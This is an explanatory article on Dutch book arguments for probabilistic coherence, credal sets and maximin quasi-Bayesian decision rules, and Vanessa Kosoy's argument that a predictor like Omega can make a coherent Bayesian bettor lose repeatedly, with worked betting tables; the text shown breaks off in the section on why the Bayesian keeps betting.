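# Dutch book arguments against Bayesian decision-making, and whether quasi-Bayesian rules escape them

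## What are a Dutch book, a Bayesian and a quasi-Bayesian?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers and statisticians have long used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, used one to argue against Bayesian decision-making. She argued that a Bayesian, roughly an agent whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, can lose bet after bet to a well-informed predictor, while an agent with less definite beliefs can decline to bet.

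The simplest Dutch book uses two tickets. A bettor gives rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance and, without noticing the inconsistency, also gives no rain a 60 per cent chance. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. At $0.60 each, both look fairly priced to the bettor, who buys the pair for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

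| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought at $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| No-rain ticket, bought at $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The bookmaker needs no opinion about the weather to do this. The bettor's two numbers are enough.

### Bets, credences and fair prices

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The bettor above has a credence of 0.6 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, like much of the literature, uses a format for bets that comes from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. A bet on a proposition has a stake *S*, the total sum at issue, and a betting quotient *q*. The buyer pays *qS*, then collects *S* if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. So the buyer gains *S* − *qS* if the proposition is true and loses *qS* if it is false. The rain ticket has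 a stake of $1 and a quotient of 0.6. The seller's gains and losses are the reverse of the buyer's, so selling a rain ticket is a way of betting against rain.

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. For a bet on a proposition *H*:

expected value = (credence in *H*) × (result if *H* is true) + (1 − credence in *H*) × (result if *H* is false)

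The rain ticket at $0.60 has an expected value of 0.6 × $0.40 + 0.4 × (−$0.60) = $0. A bet is fair according to the agent's credences if its expected value is zero, which is the case whenever the betting quotient equals the agent's credence. The same calculation for the no-rain ticket also gives zero, but the two calculations are inconsistent because the first gives dry weather a weight of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.6.

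In the classical argument, a credence sets a two-way price. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should be willing to buy or sell the $1 ticket for $0.60. This is a substantial assumption about how beliefs relate to bets, and an agent with less definite beliefs will reject it.

A sure loss is a net loss in every possible state of the world. The bettor loses $0.20 whether or not it rains, but only if somebody offers the tickets and the bettor takes both. An agent is coherent if it is not open to a Dutch book. For single credences, coherence amounts to obeying the probability axioms. No credence is negative, a logical truth gets a credence of 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Rain and no rain are incompatible and one of them must happen, so the bettor's credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. By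 the Dutch book theorem, any violation of the axioms leaves an agent open to a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and readers have disputed what he meant to show.

### What makes an agent Bayesian

Coherence in this sense constrains an agent's credences at one moment, but not how the agent should change them or act on them. For Kosoy's argument, a Bayesian is an agent with one probability function, which assigns a single credence to every proposition the agent has a view on. The agent updates that function by conditioning and chooses the option with the highest expected value.

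Conditioning is a rule for learning. When a Bayesian learns *E* and nothing else, its new credence in *X* is its old credence in *X* and *E* together, divided by its old credence in *E*:

*p*(*X* | *E*) = *p*(*X* and *E*) / *p*(*E*)

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in rain. It has a credence of 0.3 that the barometer will fall and rain will follow, and 0.1 that the barometer will fall and the day will stay dry, so its credence in a falling barometer is 0.4. Once it sees the barometer fall, its credence in rain becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the fair price of the rain ticket rises from $0.50 to $0.75. If a Bayesian starts with a credence of zero in a hypothesis, no evidence will raise it, because zero divided by any positive number is zero.

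With more than two possible outcomes, the expected value is the same kind of weighted average, taken over every state of the world. For simplicity, we usually assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last and that the agent doesn't mind risk itself. Without these assumptions, an agent could turn down a fair bet out of caution, and we could infer much less about belief from betting behaviour.

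Suppose someone quotes a price *x* for the $1 rain ticket and lets the agent choose whether to buy or sell. If the agent's credence in rain is *p*, buying has an expected value of *p* − *x* and selling has an expected value of *x* − *p*. These are the same number with opposite signs, so a Bayesian who can pick a side can always find one that looks acceptable. Unless *p* and *x* are equal, one side looks strictly better than not betting. Kosoy's argument starts from this fact.

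### Credal sets

A Bayesian's exact numbers can be hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who settles on 0.75 will struggle to explain what is wrong with 0.75001. More computing power or better introspection might not help if the evidence doesn't single out a number.

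One response is to represent an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called a credal set (the philosopher Isaac Levi's term). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinion. In the usual definition, found for example in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), the set is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every weighted average of any two functions in it. A Bayesian's credal set contains only one function.

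Take an agent whose credence in rain runs from 0.3 to 0.7, both ends included. The $1 rain ticket has an expected value of $0.30 at one end and $0.70 at the other. If a bookmaker quotes $0.50 and will trade either way, the agent's options look like this:

| Option at a price of $0.50 | If credence in rain is 0.3 | If credence in rain is 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | −$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
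| Sell the ticket | +$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column gives the worst-case expected value, which is an option's lowest expected value under any probability function in the credal set. Checking credences of 0.3 and 0.7 is enough here, because the expected value changes linearly with the credence. The worst-case expected value is still an average over rain and dry weather, so it can differ from the worst possible outcome. A buyer at $0.50 can lose the whole $0.50, but the worst-case expected value of buying is −$0.20.

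An agent that follows the last column declines both to buy and to sell. It buys the ticket below $0.30, sells it above $0.70, and does not trade in between. A Bayesian with a credence of exactly 0.5 might also decline at $0.50, but only as a way of breaking a tie. If the price drops to $0.45, the Bayesian buys, for an expected gain of $0.05. The agent with the credal set still declines, because buying has a worst-case expected value of −$0.15. A small improvement to one option is enough to decide the choice for an agent that is indifferent, but it may not be enough for an agent that has no view about which option is better.

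An example from Troffaes shows both the appeal of deciding this way and how odd the result can look. An agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. It must take one of several options, including 4 units on heads and nothing on tails; 4 units on tails and nothing on heads; 3 units on heads and 2 on tails; and a flat 2.35 units. A Bayesian takes the tails option if its credence in heads is below 2/5, the mixed option between 2/5 and 2/3, and the heads option above 2/3, so its choice depends on a number it had to make up. An agent that maximises worst-case expected value takes the flat payment, which gives 2.35 units against 2.28 for the mixed option. No Bayesian would choose the flat payment, whatever its credence in heads.

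People sometimes make choices that fit a credal set but no single probability function. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". For an agent that maximises expected value, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. An agent whose credence in blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can hold both preferences if it compares bets by their lowest probability of winning. That probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

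Some experiments find that the pattern is rarer than its fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. On their account, people are suspicious of the urn bet because in ordinary life a person who offers you a bet may well know something you don't, and a model with a single probability function can accommodate that suspicion. This explanation is directly relevant to Kosoy's case, where the other party does know more.

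An agent with a credal set still learns by conditioning. It conditions each function in the set on the new information, and the results form its new credal set. *Quasi-Bayesian Strategies for Efficient Plan Generation* (2013) applies this scheme to planning. A credal set does not by itself determine what the agent should do, so the agent also needs a decision rule. The maximin rule selects the option with the highest worst-case expected value, and the agent followed it when turning down both sides of the rain ticket. Other rules would have allowed the agent to buy or to sell. Kyburg points out in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) that people who favour convex sets of probabilities have not agreed on a decision method.

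### An old word and a new argument

The word "quasi-Bayesian" is older than Kosoy's argument. In *Quasi-Bayesian behaviour*, Girón and Ríos (1980) asked what happens to the Bayesian axioms without the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of acts. Such an agent might neither prefer buying the rain ticket to declining it, nor prefer declining it, nor regard the two as equally good. They found that the theory remained "perfectly coherent" and included the Bayesian theory as a particular case. The paper was part of a round table at the first International Congress on Bayesian Methods, in Valencia in 1979. Good, Piccinato and colleagues (1980), including Dennis Lindley and Morris DeGroot, discussed it in print in *Foundations of subjective probability and decision making*.

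Cozman (1997), in *An Informal Introduction to Quasi-Bayesian Theory*, admired the elegance of the 1980 theory but noted that it did not discuss conditioning or clearly state how the agent should decide, and set out to supply both. The 1980 theory did not tell the agent to judge acts by their worst case, so "quasi-Bayesian" has a broad sense, which covers any agent that decides with a credal set, and Kosoy's narrower sense, which adds the maximin rule. An argument that succeeds for quasi-Bayesians in the narrow sense may not apply to the others.

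Kosoy came to the subject from a problem about learning. A Bayesian learner has good guarantees when it gives the true environment positive probability, a condition called realizability. But a learner cannot hold a complete model of a world more complicated than itself, and a world that contains the learner is always more complicated than the learner. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses the Dutch book to illustrate what can go wrong when realizability fails. Omega, a predictor who knows the answers and foresees how the bettor will bet, asks one of two yes-no questions. A right answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and refusing pays nothing. Bob, a Bayesian who gives each answer an even chance, expects to gain and takes the bet, but Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong if there is one. Ingrid holds a credal set that leaves open how Omega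 picks the question, judges the bet by its worst case, and refuses.

Quasi-Bayesianism in Kosoy's sense later grew into infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel explains that sets of probability functions hold too little information for an agent to update without going back on its earlier plans. The agent also has to keep track of what it stood to gain in situations that did not arise. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the newer theory's infradistributions generalise credal sets in the same way that credal sets generalise probability distributions.

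Gelb's story of Bob and Ingrid contains two independent claims. The first is that Bayesians are exploitable. This is puzzling at first, because a Bayesian has coherent credences, and coherence was supposed to protect against Dutch books. Omega knows the answers, whereas the bookmaker with the rain tickets knew nothing about the weather, and losing to a better-informed opponent does not obviously reveal a fault in the loser's beliefs. Kosoy is not the only one to make this claim, though. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) construct Dutch books against Bayesian learners whose models are misspecified. Their agent is offered a bet after each discovery it makes, and in the starkest case it would accept every bet and end up with a net loss in every state.

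The other claim is that quasi-Bayesians are not exploitable. Ingrid's refusal shows only that an agent with a particular credal set and decision rule can turn down one kind of bet. It doesn't rule out other schemes for exploiting quasi-Bayesians, and Kyburg raises the possibility of an analogue of the classical Dutch book against agents who decide with convex sets of probabilities. Refusal can also cost the agent money. If the chance of rain is one half, the agent that declines the $1 ticket at $0.45 gives up five cents on average each time.

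## Why does avoiding a sure loss require probabilities?

The rain bettor's loss is one case of the Dutch book theorem, which philosophers commonly credit to Ramsey and de Finetti. If an agent's betting quotients violate any of the probability axioms, some finite set of bets at those quotients gives the agent a sure loss. The proof consists mostly of instructions for constructing those bets.

### A recipe for each axiom

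One formula covers both buying and selling, as in the compact proof by Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*. Let *v* be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that bets at a quotient of *q* with a stake of *S* ends up with

result = *S*(*v* − *q*)

The agent buys the ticket if the stake is positive and sells it if the stake is negative. The bookie picks the stakes, including their signs.

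Suppose the agent has a negative credence in some proposition, say −0.10. It values a $1 ticket on the proposition at minus ten cents, so it would pay a bookie ten cents to take the ticket. The agent then loses ten cents if the proposition is false and $1.10 if it is true, because it also owes the bookie the dollar.

Next, suppose the agent's credence in a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", differs from 1. If the credence is 0.90, the bookie buys the $1 ticket from the agent for $0.90 and is certain to collect $1. If the credence is 1.20, the bookie sells the agent the ticket for $1.20 and pays back only $1.

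Additivity takes three tickets. Two horses, Ash and Birch, are running in the same race and cannot both win. The agent has a credence of 0.30 that Ash will win, 0.40 that Birch will win, and 0.60 that one or the other will. The last number should be 0.70. The bookie sells the agent the two single tickets and buys the "either horse" ticket from it:

| Agent's bets, $1 tickets | Ash wins | Birch wins | Neither wins |
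|---|---|---|---|
| Buys Ash at $0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Buys Birch at $0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Sells "Ash or Birch" at $0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The total is the same in every column because the payouts cancel. If either horse wins, the agent collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on another. The agent paid $0.70 and received $0.60 for the tickets, so the total is always a loss of $0.10.

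If the credence in "either horse" is too high, the bookie reverses the three trades. In an example from Brian Skyrms's *Coherence*, the bookmaker is the victim. A rich bookmaker puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, one ounce on the same contract for Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays if either horse wins. A customer with two ounces buys both single-horse contracts, sells the bookmaker the either-horse contract for four ounces, and can start again with twice as much gold.

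Negri's proof uses four tickets so that it also covers propositions that can both be true. A ticket on *A* and a ticket on *B* together pay exactly what a ticket on "*A* or *B*" and a ticket on "*A* and *B*" pay together. If the agent prices the two pairs differently, the bookie sells the agent the more expensive pair and buys the cheaper one.

These recipes require no skill or inside knowledge. The philosopher Alan Hájek observes in his handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008) that a benefactor who knew nothing about the agent's prices could hit on the same bets by chance. Knowing the winner in advance would let a bookie take the agent's money in the actual race, but it would not guarantee that the agent loses whoever wins.

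### Why obeying the axioms is enough

The theorem would be no reason to obey the axioms if agents that obeyed them were also open to Dutch books. Hájek points out that everyone who violates the axioms will eventually die, which is no reason to obey them because everyone who obeys them will die too. The argument therefore needs a converse theorem, which John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Sherman Lehman proved independently. If an agent's betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients gives it a sure loss.

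The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a probability function, and let the agent bet at quotients equal to its credences under *p*. A bet on *H* with stake *S* then has an expected value of

*p*(*H*) × *S*(1 − *p*(*H*)) + (1 − *p*(*H*)) × (−*S* × *p*(*H*)) = 0

whether the agent buys or sells. The expected value of several bets together is the sum of their expected values, so any finite set of these bets has an expected value of zero as well. But this figure is also an average of the set's results in the various states, with weights that are never negative and that add up to 1. If the set lost money in every state, the average would be negative. So it cannot lose money in every state, and by the same reasoning it cannot make money in every state.

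The second step fails for the rain bettor. Each ticket had an expected value of zero, but no single set of weights gave both values, so adding them did not give the expected value of the pair.

The proof rules out only bets that lose in every state. A coherent agent that gives zero credence to something possible, say that a meteorite will hit the racecourse, regards a ticket that pays $1 if it happens as worthless and will sell it for nothing. The agent cannot gain from the sale and may lose a dollar. Kemeny showed that one further axiom, which he called "highly controversial", is necessary and sufficient to exclude such bets. In Hájek's formulation, the agent may be certain only of what its evidence logically entails. But, as the philosopher John Earman pointed out, an agent that learns by conditioning becomes certain of things that are not logical truths.

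The restriction to finite sets is also necessary. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. She does better to eat each piece, considered by itself. But if she eats them all, she is worse off than if she had eaten none. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that a perfectly rational agent can be open to an infinite Dutch book.

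### From a theorem to a norm

Both theorems concern betting quotients, and neither mentions rationality. Getting from them to a rule about belief takes further premises, and there is no agreed list. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, wrote that he knew of no satisfactory statement of the argument before attempting his own. Hájek's outline, with its background assumptions written out, comes to this:

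1. An agent with a credence of *p* in a proposition finds it acceptable to buy a bet on the proposition at a quotient of *p*, and equally acceptable to sell one.
2. If an agent finds each of several bets acceptable, it finds it acceptable to take them all together.
3. If an agent's betting quotients violate the probability axioms, some finite set of bets at those quotients gives it a sure loss.
4. If its betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients does.
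5. An agent is irrational if it is open to a sure loss that it could have excluded by obeying the axioms.
6. Therefore a rational agent's credences obey the probability axioms.

Much of the later dispute about credal sets depends on the two-sided betting premise, the assumption that an agent will take either side of any bet at its own price. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. If it only bought tickets at those prices, it would pay $0.80 for a pair that returns $1, so the bookie can guarantee a profit only if the agent will also sell at $0.40. An agent that pays up to $0.40 for either ticket but demands at least $0.60 to sell one is safe, since selling both would bring in $1.20 against a payout of $1. The theorem does not settle whether a rational agent may have different buying and selling prices.

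The premise also contains part of the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden pointed out that the usual formula for expected value already assumes that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, because it weights the loss by one minus the credence in the proposition. If the rain bettor, with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, instead weights each result by the actual credence in it, buying the rain ticket at $0.60 has an expected value of 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60 = −$0.12. The bettor would then refuse to buy either ticket at $0.60 but would sell both at that price, for a sure gain of $0.20. So the original Dutch book depends on the bettor pricing tickets in the standard way as well as on the two credences.

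Credences can also differ from prices for more ordinary reasons. Darrell Rowbottom noted that a seller gets money now and may have to pay later, so selling can be worth more than buying at the same price. A bet may have side effects, or concern something nobody can ever check. Credences also affect more than prices. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) illustrates this point, which it credits to the philosopher David Christensen, with someone who is highly confident of a partner's love. This person would pay a good price for a bet on it, but also feels joy, makes plans and hopes that the love will last. Any of these connections can fail while the others hold, and none is obviously the one that makes the state a credence. This is a serious problem for de Finetti, who identified credences with betting quotients. Those who accept a looser connection have to explain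 why a rule for prices should also be a rule for beliefs.

### Refusing to bet, and betting the other way round

An incoherent agent loses nothing if nobody offers it the bets, or if it recognizes them and turns them down. The mere possibility of a clever bookie is a weak reason to change one's beliefs. Hájek compares it to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which you can rule out by never going there. Whether you should go depends on how likely that death is and on what you would miss. Insisting that an agent accepts every bet with an expected value of zero or more doesn't help, because real agents often decline such bets.

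Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to block this escape by starting with an agent that has to bet. The agent announces its quotients, and an opponent then dictates the stakes and directions. Hájek describes a version that goes back to de Finetti, in which a "Dutchman" chooses the stakes after the agent announces its numbers, and the agent receives the highest total payoff possible in any state. The Dutchman can set every stake to zero, so the agent can't be sure of more than breaking even. Against a clever Dutchman, it does worse than break even exactly when its numbers violate the axioms.

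The agent should clearly announce coherent numbers in this game, but it doesn't follow that it should believe them. Suppose it must post a quotient for a mathematical sentence that it knows is either logically true or logically false, but it doesn't know which. If it posts 0.5, an opponent who knows the answer can take half the stake either way, whereas if it posts 1, it loses nothing if the sentence is true. So posting 1 may well be the better move, even though a credence of 0.5 fits the evidence better. Skyrms goes further, arguing that a bookmaker would do well to post incoherent odds if he knew that the only customer in town would run every Dutch book in reverse, guaranteeing the bookmaker a profit.

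Hájek's "Czech Book Argument" starts from this reversal. If each purchase in a Dutch book becomes a sale and each sale a purchase, the agent's sure loss becomes a sure gain. The rain bettor, for example, could have sold both tickets for $1.20 and paid out $1. Agents that obey the axioms have no such opportunity at their own prices, because the converse theorem excludes sure gains as well as sure losses. So if being open to a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, being open to a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to violate them.

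His repair is to have the agent accept every bet it considers fair or favourable, so that it buys at its price or below and sells at its price or above. A coherent agent can then make sure gains, just as an incoherent one can. With credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, it buys both tickets if somebody offers them at $0.45 each, and makes $0.10 whatever the weather. It is still safe from sure losses, because bets that each have an expected value of zero or more cannot together lose money in every state. The incoherent agent remains exposed to sure losses because it still accepts the fair bets in the original Dutch book.

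The repair restores the asymmetry, but it requires an agent that accepts every bet that looks fair or better. Bob followed this policy when he took Omega's bet. The repair also doesn't address the original worry about refusal, since an agent can still decline a bet that looks favourable.

### Bets that are acceptable only one at a time

The argument for additivity uses three bets, and an agent might accept each one alone but not all three together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might risk $2 on either of two wagers for a chance to win enough for a newspaper, but not $4 on both, because losing both would mean walking home. Bets can also affect one another in ways that have nothing to do with money. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him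 betting on politics, so betting on Labour would make him less confident that she is in a good mood.

Skyrms answers this by measuring payoffs in utility instead of money. He gives the worst payoff in the situation a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Any other payoff has a utility of *x* if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best payoff with probability *x* and the worst otherwise. On this scale, the dollars that would have paid for the bus count for more than the dollars that would have bought the newspaper. Skyrms then distinguishes holding two bets at once from their mathematical sum, which is a single arrangement whose utility in each state is the sum of the two bets' utilities. The argument for additivity needs only the mathematical sum. He suggests that someone who objects that physical bets don't add up is like someone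 who mixes a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, gets less than two quarts of liquid, and concludes that arithmetic is wrong. Placing one bet also can't change the chances of winning another, because he now treats bets as lists of what the agent gets in each state rather than as events in the world.

This answer works, but it makes the Dutch book less important to the argument. The usual definition of utility rests on a representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility under some probability function. Hájek observes that this theorem already provides an argument for the probability axioms, so the Dutch book may not be needed. Skyrms accepts the connection and sees it as a strength. He thinks that any critic of Dutch books who wants to raise more than a superficial objection must also challenge utility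 theory and the representation theorems. That is fair, but the conditions on preferences then need defending, including the condition that an agent can compare any two options, which Girón and Ríos gave up.

### Truths that the agent does not know

Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may have a credence of 0.9 in it. They would accept $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true, and would lose ten cents in every possible state, since a theorem cannot be false. Yet given their evidence, it could be sensible for them to have a credence of 0.9 and foolish to be certain.

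The converse theorem fails if we weaken the axiom to require certainty only about tautologies of propositional logic, which are true because of how words like "and", "or" and "not" combine. An agent could obey the weaker axiom and still bet against "if Socrates is wise, then something is wise", or against "nothing is both red and green all over", and it would be sure to lose. If we strengthen the axiom to cover every necessary truth, the converse holds, but the agent has to be certain that water is H₂O, which chemists had to discover by experiment. An axiom that covers only logical truths falls between these two, but it is still demanding, because no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

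Hájek takes the argument to be about ideal agents that already know all of logic. This preserves the theorems but makes the norm less useful to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the concern that an agent could avoid the sure loss by having no opinion about Fermat's theorem, and it is hard to see why that would be more rational than weighing incomplete evidence.

### A sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency

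Most of these objections treat the Dutch book as a forecast that an incoherent agent will, or at least could, lose money. Christensen showed that even a true forecast of this kind would not establish that the agent's beliefs are defective. If a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who violated the probability axioms, people would have an excellent practical reason to obey the axioms, but incoherent beliefs would be no more defective than before.

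Many philosophers therefore read the argument differently, tracing their reading to Ramsey. He wrote that for someone who broke the laws of probability, choice "would depend on the precise form" in which the options came. Skyrms takes this dependence to be the real complaint, and the cunning bettor to be a dramatic device. For example, the agent at the races values a ticket on Ash and a ticket on Birch at $0.70 together, but values a single ticket on "Ash or Birch" at $0.60, even though the pair and the single ticket pay exactly the same whoever wins. The agent has put two prices on one thing, which Brad Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency".

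On this reading, it no longer matters that the agent can refuse to bet, or that a friendly bookie might reverse the bets so that the agent is sure to gain. The agent has two prices for one prospect even if it never bets. A loss counts against the agent only if it reveals a fault that the agent could in principle discover by examining its own credences, which excludes losses that depend on the opponent knowing more about the facts.

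The philosopher Susan Vineberg objected that violating the axioms doesn't always involve valuing the same thing in two ways. The person with a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's theorem may have made only one judgement. An agent that has the same credence in every proposition violates the axioms but never gives the same thing two prices. The inconsistency reading is most convincing for additivity, but even there the pair and the single ticket are the same prospect only if values add up. Someone who rejects the package premise will say that it isn't inconsistent to accept two bets separately and decline them together.

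Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) raises a different objection, that the inconsistency reading finds the fault in the wrong place. It begins with an agent that is more confident of *P* than of "*P* or *Q*". That seems to be a fault in what the agent believes, much like believing *P* while disbelieving "*P* or *Q*", and it would still seem so if the agent had no interest in bets. Christensen's own argument replaces the claim that agents will accept bets at their credences with the claim that their credences *sanction* those bets as fair. He considers a "simple agent", which values only money and values every dollar equally. If its credences sanction a set of bets that are logically guaranteed to lose it money, its credences are defective. He argues that because the defect is in the credences, the same credences would be defective in any agent.

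Vineberg replied that "sanctions as fair" is vague, and that each way of making it precise reintroduces preferences. Credences sanction a bet only together with some view about what is worth having. The simple agent's fault may therefore lie in the combination of its credences and preferences, and an agent with the same credences but different preferences may not have it. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had tried something similar, identifying a credence with the betting quotient that the agent considers fair. But an agent can have a credence of 0.5 in a sentence it knows to be either logically true or logically false, and also know that 0.5 is not a fair quotient for it. Patrick Maher argued that their attempt to define fairness without appealing to preference or utility fails, and he later criticised Christensen's revised argument.

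These criticisms still allow a more modest conclusion, roughly the one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches. An agent that has incoherent credences and evaluates bets by expected value will approve, one by one, of bets that together defeat its aims. That is a fault in how it evaluates options. Showing that incoherent credences are irrational in themselves would require a further argument that rational agents must connect their beliefs to bets in this way.

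### What counts as a guaranteed loss?

In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Anna Mahtani doubts that the theorems can justify any norm, and she questions what they mean by a "guaranteed" loss. A loss is guaranteed if it occurs in every state, but it is unclear which states count. If they are all the ways the world could have been, then anyone who is less than certain that George Orwell was Eric Blair is open to a Dutch book, because Orwell could not have been anyone else. If they are all the ways the world might be as far as the agent can tell, then an agent with this uncertainty may not be open to one.

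Other authors count only the worlds in which the agent has the credences it actually has, since those credences are what the bookie knows. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in some proposition but is only 80 per cent sure that this is its credence. The bookie buys a $1 ticket on "your credence is 0.5" from the agent for $0.80 and collects the $1. The agent loses $0.20 in every world that counts, so under this definition its uncertainty about its own credence makes it incoherent. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani had earlier proposed a stricter test, which requires a loss under any interpretation of the claims involved, so that only their logical form matters. The arguments for the probability axioms pass this test, but a similar argument that people should trust their own future credences fails it.

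In her later paper, she asks how anyone could choose among these readings. If agents are irrational when they are open to a Dutch book on some possible reading, almost everybody is irrational, and if they must be open to one on every reading, nobody is. Giving each reading its own sense of "irrational" would make the word meaningless. The obvious remaining option is to pick the reading on which the right agents count as irrational, but then we have used our judgement about who is irrational to select the theorem, and cannot use the theorem to support that judgement. Someone who doubts the probability axioms can reject the reading.

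The rain bettor loses $0.20 on every reading of "guaranteed loss" that Mahtani takes from the literature, although those readings differ over cases like Orwell's name and an agent's knowledge of its own mind. Mahtani objects to resting the argument on this agreement, because whether anyone has defended a reading in print is an accident, and the theorem itself doesn't rule out stranger ones. For instance, if the actual world is the only state that counts, then everyone who loses a bet has suffered a guaranteed loss.

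## How does a predictor make a Bayesian lose bet after bet?

The bookmaker with the rain tickets exploited two inconsistent prices. Omega doesn't need its victim to make any mistake of that kind. Kosoy first set out the argument in a short online post, before she and Appel published their work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. The victim there is Alice, a Bayesian with perfectly coherent credences, and the argument has four steps:

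1. Alice has no need to randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two options has an expected value halfway between theirs, so it never beats the better one. At least one of her best policies is therefore deterministic, and she follows such a policy.
2. If Alice can choose her side of a bet, at least one side has an expected value of zero or more, so she accepts.
3. Omega knows more than Alice and can predict her. It offers only bets on which she will choose the losing side.
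4. Alice takes each bet and loses, for as long as Omega has bets to offer.

Kosoy grants that Alice may know, in some sense, that Omega is cheating, but claims that Bayesian decision-making gives Alice no justification for turning the bets down.

The second step has a small gap, because Alice could decline a bet if both sides were worth exactly zero to her. The two-question bet closes it by paying $1.10 for a right answer and charging only $1 for a wrong one.

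### The two-question bet

This is the bet that Bob accepted in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Call the two questions A and B. Bob, who gives each answer an even chance, treats them as independent. Suppose he would bet yes on either, though Omega could exploit any other fixed plan just as well. Its choice of question then depends on the answers:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result from betting yes |
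|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes | No | B | −$1.00 |
| No | Yes | A | −$1.00 |
| No | No | Either | −$1.00 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so Bob's average result per round is

1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1.00 = −$0.475

Bob estimated his expected gain as 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $1.00 = +$0.05. He was right that he would answer each of A and B correctly half the time. But he answers only the question Omega picks, and he gets it right only when he would have got both right.

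If *r* is the probability that Bob would get both questions right, his average result is 2.1*r* − 1 dollars, which is positive only if *r* is above about 0.476. Bob loses on average because A and B are independent, which makes *r* only 1/4. If A and B always had the same answer and Bob bet yes on both, he would be right on both half the time. Omega would then gain nothing from choosing the question, and Bob would earn the five cents he expected on average.

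With more questions to choose from, Omega does better still. Bob gets *n* independent questions all right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so his average result is 2.1/2ⁿ − 1 dollars:

| Questions Omega can choose from | Chance that Bob is right on all | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$0.05 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$0.475 |
| 3 | 1/8 | −$0.74 |
| 5 | 1/32 | −$0.93 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | −$0.998 |

The average approaches a loss of the full dollar, as in Alice's case, where Omega could always find a bet she would get wrong. Even if better information made Bob right on each question nine times out of ten, he would make a profit only when Omega had seven or fewer questions. With eight, his chance of being right on all of them would be 0.43, and he would lose about ten cents a round on average.

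### Why Bob keeps betting

Bob's obvious reply seems to be to grow suspicious of the offer and treat it as evidence. He can do this because his joint probability distribution covers which question Omega asks as well as the answers. When he hears the question, he can condition on Omega's having chosen it.

Let *p* be his credence in yes after he has taken all this into account. The two sides of the bet are then worth, in dollars:

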